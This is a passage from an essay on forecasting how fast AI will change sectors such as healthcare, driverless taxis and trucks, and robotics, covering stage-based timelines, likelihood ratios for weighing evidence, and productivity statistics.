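The median expert thus expects rapid AI progress to greatly improve health, but over decades. Deaths from the three diseases would fall by about 6% a year with rapid progress and 1.5% with slow progress. Many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be a key factor in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high.

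Mayland's taxi forecast is a good model of the method. He checked the definitions and the baseline, assumed the share would double every year, and looked for reasons it might not. Three doublings from 0.27% give 2.2% in 2027, and six give 17.3% in 2030. He suspects that the other experts tied their forecasts for driverless cars too closely to AI progress. In his view, capabilities accumulate, but regulation and city-by-city expansion slow their deployment.

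Waymo's published figures suggest it now gives roughly four to five times as many rides as at the end of 2024. If total ride-hailing trips haven't changed much, the driverless share is a little over 1%, which so far matches Mayland's forecast almost exactly. To reach 7.3% by the end of 2027, driverless rides would have to grow more than fivefold in about a year.

### Correcting for both errors

Forecasts can be too slow about AI capabilities and too fast about sectors, even when one person makes both. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's interview, Hassabis suggested at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems in mathematics. Most experts thought this far too optimistic. But Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years,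 and Claude has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Hassabis also gave the end of 2025 as the date for Isomorphic's first drug trials, but none had started by then. He later said he had misspoken.

Even in mathematics, official recognition is slow. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize only after a solution has been published for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance that AI would have an officially recognised solution by 2027. He will almost certainly be right, although the mathematics itself came much sooner than most people expected.

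People underestimate AI capability mainly because they give too much weight to older, slower trends. Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, and progress stayed on the faster one. He also treated gains in test scores as additive. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a tiny score may reach a high score sooner than it seems. Forecasters can correct for this by extending the recent trend in proportional terms and allowing for the chance that it speeds up.

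Company leaders' forecasts need a different correction. Todd found that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18, so their forecast times should be multiplied by one to three. Hassabis's two to three years would then become two to nine, although a rule based on forecasts of a few months may not hold for longer ones.

Sector forecasts tend to predict change too soon because several things have to go right. If a service needs four steps, and each has an independent 70% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all four do is only $0.7^4\approx24\%$. Forecasters who picture the finished service easily overlook this. *Autonomous Vehicles* (World Economic Forum, 2025) notes that early forecasts put mass adoption of driverless cars in the 2020s, and this oversight may be one reason why. It is better to start from the sector's own growth rate, then imagine that the forecast has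 failed and ask why, which Mayland calls a pre-mortem. He thought of an accident followed by a regulatory backlash. One year without growth would cut his 2030 figure from 17.3% to about 8.6%.

This correction applies to uses that need permission or equipment. Software that needs only a subscription has beaten expectations, as the figures for revenue and AI-assisted work show.

Forecasters also need wider ranges. Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the outcome, and the answers to one question were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right. If someone's 90% ranges contain the outcome half the time, and the errors are normally distributed, the ranges should be about 2.4 times as wide.

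AI can now help with some of this work. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to find out how well AI forecasters handle conditional ones. One such question is how soon trucks will drive themselves if an AGI-level advance happens.

### A worked example: driverless trucks

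Suppose someone wants to know when driverless trucks will cover 10% of long-distance truck miles in the United States. The forecast starts at the beginning of 2027 and divides the wait into four stages, each with an illustrative range for how long it will take. Each stage has a 10% chance of taking less time than its range and a 10% chance of taking more.

| Stage | Range | Middle | Reason for the range |
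|---|---|---|---|
| Working product | 1–3 years | 2 years | Aurora already drives in Texas, but with an observer in the cab |
| Permission in enough states | 1–5 years | 3 years | California didn't allow even testing until 2026 |
| Production capacity | 1–5 years | 3 years | Large factories take about two years to build, and suppliers have to expand too |
| Adoption, up to 10% of miles | 2–10 years | 6 years | Hauliers replace their trucks gradually |

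The adoption range comes from a simple calculation. If hauliers replace a tenth of their trucks each year and half of the new ones are driverless, the driverless share grows by five percentage points a year and reaches 10% in two years. If only a tenth of the new ones are driverless, reaching 10% takes ten years. This assumes that every truck covers the same distance, but driverless trucks can run almost around the clock, so the true times could be shorter.

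The middle values add up to 14 years, which gives early 2041. Adding all the short ends and all the long ends gives 5 to 23 years, but this range is too wide, because four stages will rarely all go very well or very badly. If they are independent, and each range is symmetrical, the distance from the middle to either end of the combined range is

$$\sqrt{1^2+2^2+2^2+4^2}=5\text{ years}.$$

The forecast is then 9 to 19 years, or early 2036 to early 2046. The true range is probably somewhat wider, since one terrible crash could both delay permission and put off buyers.

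#### When stages overlap

Companies don't have to finish one stage before they start the next. A manufacturer can expand its factory while the states are still deciding, although it risks having nothing to sell.

| Arrangement | Middle estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage waits for the one before | 14 years | 2041 |
| Factories expand while states decide | About 12 years | 2039 |
| Also, two years of adoption take place in states that already allow the trucks | About 10 years | 2037 |
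| Also, the last year of development provides evidence for permission | About 9 years | 2036 |

Production and permission each take three years in the middle case, but running them at the same time saves only about two years. Both are done only when the slower one finishes, which takes nearly four years on average because both durations are uncertain.

Overlap brings the date forward by five years in this example, while a perfect driving system tomorrow would save at most the two years of the first stage. But an AI that also removed the later obstacles could change the forecast completely. Suppose a forecaster gives that view a 20% chance of being right, and would then expect a 60% chance of reaching the target by the end of 2032. Under the original forecast, with no overlap, the chance is about 2%. Together they give

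$$0.8\times0.02+0.2\times0.6\approx14\%.$$

Nearly all the probability of an early date therefore comes from a view the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. A company that would lose a lot from an early change should still prepare for it.

#### Which stage to research

The stage with the widest range usually deserves the most research. Here that is adoption, which accounts for 64% of the variance (16 of 25). If better information narrowed the adoption range from 2–10 years to 4–8, the combined range would shrink from 14 ± 5 years to 14 ± 3.6. Knowing exactly when the product will work would shrink the combined range only to 14 ± 4.9.

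So a forecaster would learn more about this date from the age of trucks on the road and hauliers' purchasing plans than from the next AI model's scores. AI progress matters more to the forecast for a household robot, because nobody knows when one will work well enough to sell. If getting permission and building the factory overlap, and permission is certain to take longer, a more precise estimate of the factory's completion date won't change the forecast.

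## Telling real sector change from hype

Someone who has forecast driverless trucks for 2041 will read news about them every week. Most of it should hardly move the date, because it would have appeared whether or not the sector was changing.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a forecast

Suppose there are two explanations for a piece of news. Either the sector is changing fast, or general AI capability is rising while the sector carries on much as before. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the sector is changing fast, divided by its probability if only AI capability is rising. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

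$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{fast change})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{only AI capability rising})}.$$

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that patient care is changing fast, which is odds of 1 to 3. A medical AI company then raises $1 billion. The forecaster would give such a deal a 90% probability if care were changing fast, but still 75% if it weren't, because investors fund companies for what they might achieve. The deal is therefore 1.2 times as likely if care is changing fast, which raises the odds from 0.33 to 0.4 and the probability to about 29%.

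Suppose hospitals report on scans in half the time they needed a year ago. The forecaster would give this a 60% chance of happening if the sector were changing fast and a 10% chance if it weren't. Since it is six times as likely under fast change, the odds of fast change rise from 1:3 to 2:1, and the probability rises from 25% to about 67%.

If the reports had not become faster, the ratio would have been $0.4/0.9\approx0.44$, and the 25% would have dropped to 13%. A forecaster who looks only at news of changes will miss this evidence, since newspapers seldom report that waiting times stayed the same.

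It is also easy to count the same evidence several times. If one wave of enthusiasm produced five funding rounds, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one. Treating them as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each, would overstate the evidence, giving a combined ratio of $1.2^5\approx2.5$ and a probability of 45%.

### Evidence from weak to strong

The ratios here are illustrations, and a forecaster should adjust them to the case. The last column starts from 25% each time.

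| Evidence | Ratio | New probability | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding and valuations | 1.1 | 27% | Investors pay for expectations |
| Demonstrations | 1.2 | 29% | The makers choose the conditions and the best attempt |
| General benchmarks | 1.2 | 29% | The tested version may not be the one on sale |
| Sector benchmarks | 1.5 | 33% | Test cases differ from everyday ones |
| Pilots | 2 | 40% | The customer may not continue |
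| Paid service without a person on hand | 4 | 57% | Companies choose the place and period |
| Falling human help rate and cost per unit | 6 | 67% | Easier work lowers both |
| Measured outcomes | 8 | 73% | Outcomes often improve anyway |
| Sector statistics | 10 | 77% | Definitions change |

General benchmarks are usually more trustworthy than videos, but they get no higher ratio here because both explanations already assume that AI is improving.

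#### Money, videos and test scores

Valuations, investment totals and executives' statements are weak evidence that a sector is changing. Investors valued Olive AI, which sold automation software to American hospitals, at $4 billion in 2021, but it closed in 2023. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, treat the $252.3 billion that companies invested in AI in 2024 as a sign of where capital is going, not as a direct measure of new productive capital. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, even though its effects aren't clear in aggregate data.

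In 2018 the truck maker Nikola published a video of its electric truck moving along a road. The company conceded in 2020 that the truck had been rolling downhill without power. Genuine videos can mislead too. A robot that succeeds in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20, and the company needs only one success for the film. A video's value as evidence therefore depends on how likely the company was to get such footage even if the robot usually fails.

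LMArena ranks general-purpose models by having people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. In April 2025 a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation came second. When LMArena later ranked the version that developers could download, it came 32nd. As with the two ARC-AGI-3 setups, a forecaster has to check what was tested.

Benchmarks from the sector are better, but they often use tidier cases than those found in practice. The American company Epic sells hospitals a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By the company's own figures, the program gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than one without it 76 to 83% of the time. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that the figure was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. At the warning threshold they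 examined, the program missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

#### Pilots and paid services

Renewal at full price is much stronger evidence of real change than the number of sites in a pilot. Walmart had Bossa Nova robots scanning shelves in about 500 shops, and Bossa Nova planned to reach 1,000. Walmart ended the contract in 2020 even though the robots worked, reportedly because staff already walking the aisles to collect online orders could find empty shelves more cheaply.

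Even for a paid service, the choice of place and period can change the headline. In October 2026, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week, and Elon Musk called it no contest. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, notes that Waymo still drove seven times as many miles nationally each week. Mileage is also a poor measure of service quality. In June, Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) had described problems that a mileage count leaves out.

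A falling rate of human help is strong evidence of real improvement, provided the work hasn't become easier and the count includes the right events. California used to ask companies testing driverless cars to report disengagements, the times when a person or the system switched off automated driving. A careful company that frequently switched it off looked worse than a careless one. The California DMV now defines a new measure based on system failures that affect the driving itself, which companies and others had requested because disengagement reports included many routine switch-offs unrelated to safety. Forecasters can't treat the old and new figures as one continuous series. Cost per ride or per task needs similar care, since a company can leave remote staff out of the calculation.

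#### Outcomes and statistics

A programme in Camden, New Jersey, sent nurses and social workers to people who kept returning to hospital. A comparison of the six months before and after patients joined suggested that admissions had fallen by 38 percentage points. But a randomised trial by Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) found that 62.3% of patients in the programme returned to hospital within 180 days, compared with 61.7% of those outside it. Patients had joined when they were unusually ill, and many would have improved anyway. An AI service for patients in a crisis would look effective in a before-and-after comparison for the same reason. The Swedish mammography trial avoided this problem by assigning women at random.

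Users' impressions can't replace measurement. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found that measured productivity gains lag behind the gains executives perceive.

Official statistics are the hardest evidence for a company to manipulate, but a change in survey method can look like a surge in adoption. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau widened its survey question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* reports that the adoption rate immediately rose from about 10% to 17%.

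The rate then stayed between 17% and 20% until May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 37%. Survey results depend as much on what is counted as on how the questions are worded. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025, in which about 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of people used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three figures can be right, because large firms employ many people and most of their staff may never use AI.

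### Did the advance cause the change?

A sector can change fast for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, such as new money or a new law. If better reasoning is the cause, the growth rate should change after the advance, and change more where reasoning was the limiting factor. Where something else was the limit, there should be no break. Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the growth rates before and after the advance where reasoning was the limit, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ the rates elsewhere. The estimated effect is

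$$D=(a_1-a_0)-(b_1-b_0).$$

In a hospital, for example, reading scans depends mostly on reasoning, while the number of hip operations depends on operating theatres and surgeons. If scans are reported faster but the number of hip operations doesn't rise, AI is a plausible cause of the faster reporting. If both improve by the same amount, the hospital has probably hired more people.

St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) gives figures for output per worker that allow a rough calculation:

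| Growth per year | 2010–2026 average | Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sector | 7.68% | 13.70% | 6.02 points |
| Whole US economy | 1.22% | 2.17% | 0.95 points |

In the latest year the information sector grew 11.5 points faster than the economy, but it has been growing faster than the economy since 2010. Subtracting the usual gap leaves $D\approx5.1$ points, which is still large but rests on one year. The sector includes data centres, so part of the gain may come from customers buying more computing power rather than from people in the sector working better. The Kansas City Fed found that the sector's contribution to productivity had indeed shifted towards data processing, hosting and publishing by mid-2025.

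#### Choosing the comparison in advance

A forecaster can find AI in any fast-growing industry, so finding it there is not evidence that AI caused the growth. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) describes a better design, which sorts firms by the share of their payroll that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, went to work generative AI could do. It then checks whether the more exposed firms were already growing faster, and whether the result holds when the most exposed industries are left out. Without these checks, the shift in demand for digital services after the pandemic could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

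Checking earlier trends matters because a productivity gap that existed before AI is evidence of AI's effect only if it has since widened. Davis's *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity* reports that productivity in finance, information, and professional and technical services, the three most exposed parts of the US economy, has grown by 3.7% a year since early 2024, compared with 1.7% elsewhere. But Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, found that industries with high AI adoption were already growing faster before the pandemic, according to Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026).

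Davis partly answers this with a second comparison, between countries. A sector's exposure is the same in every country, but people use AI much more in some countries than in others. Use of Claude per working-age person is 3.69 times the world average in the United States and 1.85 times in the European Union. Exposed sectors have not grown faster in the EU as a whole, and across countries the link between exposure and growth is stronger where people use more AI. This is close to what the test requires, but Davis rightly calls it a correlation, because countries that use Claude a lot may also have stronger technology companies or more investment.

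The results by industry are weaker. The Kansas City Fed found that industries with higher adoption grew faster, but adoption explained less than 3% of the variation in industries' contributions to the national pickup. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturing used less AI. Syverson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, compared 2019–2025 with 2007–2019 and couldn't rule out that the link between adoption and productivity acceleration was due to chance. Retail weakens the link because its productivity accelerated a lot although few retailers had adopted AI. The link is more than twice as strong without retail, but he warns that dropping an inconvenient sector is "treading on thin statistical ice".

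So AI may have helped the exposed sectors since 2024, but this isn't proven. All these data end before GPT-6 Astra, so we can't use them to judge the reasoning gain of 2026.

#### Three tests to run now

The same comparison works inside the sectors of the common claim, if the forecaster picks both sides of it before the data arrive.

In drug development, an AGI-level advance should raise the number of candidates entering human trials above its trend before it shortens the trials. If trials get shorter without an increase in candidates, the cause is probably a regulatory change.

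Better reasoning should reduce the trouble driverless taxis have with rare situations, such as road closures and police directions, much more than it reduces their delays in ordinary heavy traffic. If both fall by similar amounts, the company may have moved its taxis to quieter streets.

A robot that benefits from better reasoning should need less time to set up for a new task and recover from more of its mistakes. It may still drop objects as often as before. If it also drops far fewer objects, a better hand or specific training is a more likely cause of that improvement than better reasoning.

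### Real change that the figures miss

National productivity statistics are a poor way to judge whether AI is bringing real change, so experts can disagree completely about what they show. Sceptics often point out that AI has not yet transformed these statistics. Fortune (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saying in February that AI is everywhere "except in the incoming macroeconomic data". The same month, Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the productivity take-off was finally visible.

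The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that US nonfarm business output per hour grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the latest quarter available. On 8 December the agency raised this to 2.4% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

Whether productivity growth of 2.4% is high depends on the baseline. It looks like a clear acceleration from the 1.5% a year between late 2007 and late 2019, but ordinary next to the 2.2% average since 1947. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* uses a baseline of about 1.3%, from 2013 to 2019, and finds that growth has nearly doubled since 2022, but it considers the data too thin to credit AI with the increase.

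Figures for single quarters are even less reliable. The revision raised the third quarter's annualised rate from 3.6% to 4.9%, and Quartz (2026) reported that the first quarter's had been revised from 0.8% to 0.3%, so an argument based on either preliminary figure would have needed rewriting.

#### What output per hour can and can't show

Output per hour can rise without any new idea if companies give each worker more equipment or run their existing equipment for longer. Tedeschi attributes most of the recent gain to fuller use of existing factories, servers and hotel rooms. Total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together, has changed little. Average output per hour also rises when low-productivity workers leave. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from The Economist, gives the example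 of tighter immigration policy, which has removed workers from farming and construction.

A low national growth figure can be just as misleading. The information sector employs 1.8% of American workers, but each produces roughly four times as much as the average worker, so the sector accounts for around 7% of output. Its extra six points of growth would add about 0.4 points to the national rate, which is close to the 0.3-point revision the agency has just made to its annual figure. A smaller sector could double its growth without noticeably changing the national rate.

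In healthcare, output per hour in nonfarm business would hardly register even a transformation of American hospitals by AI, because the figure excludes government and non-profit institutions, and most of those hospitals are one or the other. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates AI's contribution indirectly because the US national accounts have no line for it.

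Statistics also understate output while companies spend staff time reorganising, as the J-curve describes. Syverson writes that this period could last well over a decade for earlier technologies.

#### The 1990s looked uncertain too

The computer and internet boom is the best example of why waiting for certainty is a mistake. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of high growth. With today's data, the model clearly identifies the late 1990s as such a period. With data only up to 1997, the estimated probability was rising but still far from certainty, although the boom had already started. Economists at the time had even less reliable figures, because the data had not yet been revised.

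For the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% probability based on output per hour and 21% based on total factor productivity. The two measures diverged similarly in the mid-1990s, so a boom is possible, but one earlier case isn't enough to call it likely.

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far and that the recent pickup mostly began too early for generative AI to explain it. They still think large and persistent effects are likely. The 2.4% deserves a likelihood ratio close to 1, because ordinary growth would be unsurprising whether or not hospitals, taxi fleets or factories were about to change, and because the third quarter ended less than a month after GPT-6 Astra's release.

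### What to watch in each sector

A short list of indicators, set now, is a better guide than the national figure. The table lists two for each sector. One should respond early if reasoning is what limits progress, and the other depends more on trials, equipment, permission or the number of machines.

| Sector | Measure | Publisher and frequency | Rapid change would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug development | New drugs entering a first human trial | Public trial registries, continuously | Twice the 2016–2025 trend |
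| | Median time from first human trial to approval | IQVIA, yearly | Under 8 years, two years running |
| Patient care | Time from a scan to the report | NHS England, monthly | Half the 2026 median |
| | Time from a doctor's request to the scan | NHS England, monthly | A quarter below the 2026 median |
| Driving | Remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles | California regulators, quarterly | Under 2.5, with cars back on freeways |
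| | Paid driverless rides in California | California regulators, quarterly | Three times as many as a year earlier |
| Robots | Human interventions on a production line | Nobody regularly | Fewer than one an hour over 1,000 paid hours |
| | US manufacturing output per hour | Bureau of Labor Statistics, quarterly | Growth of 3% a year for two years |

The thresholds should lie outside normal variation. IQVIA's median clinical development time has recently varied by about a year without falling below 8.9 years, so a median under 8 years for two years would be hard to attribute to chance. Abundant AI reasoning could also fill the registries with weak drug candidates, so a doubling in the number registered would not mean the drugs were better.

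Comparing the two English waiting times, from request to scan and from scan to report, helps test whether AI caused a change, since AI can read images but can't add scanners. If the wait for the report halved while the wait for the scan stayed the same, that would point to AI. The request-to-scan threshold is lower because adding scanners and staff takes years, so even a fall of a quarter would be remarkable.

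Waymo's rate of remote stops has been steady, so a fall below 2.5 would be easy to recognise. Its rides have doubled in less than a year, so only a tripling would clearly exceed the old trend. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* requires companies to report system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. These reports would show if a company had cut its remote stops by letting cars brake hard or block the road.

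Robotics has the worst data of the three sectors. No public body records how often people have to help factory robots, so forecasters depend on what buyers choose to disclose, and satisfied buyers are more willing to talk. The International Federation of Robotics counts industrial robots every year, but it counts a conventional welding arm the same as a machine that can learn new tasks.

Manufacturing productivity reacts slowly but is hard to manipulate. It fell by 0.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 and has grown by only 0.3% a year since late 2019, compared with a long-run average of 2%. Two years of 3% growth would be a remarkable break. Robots would be only one possible explanation, so a forecaster should check whether growth was fastest in the factories that had installed them.
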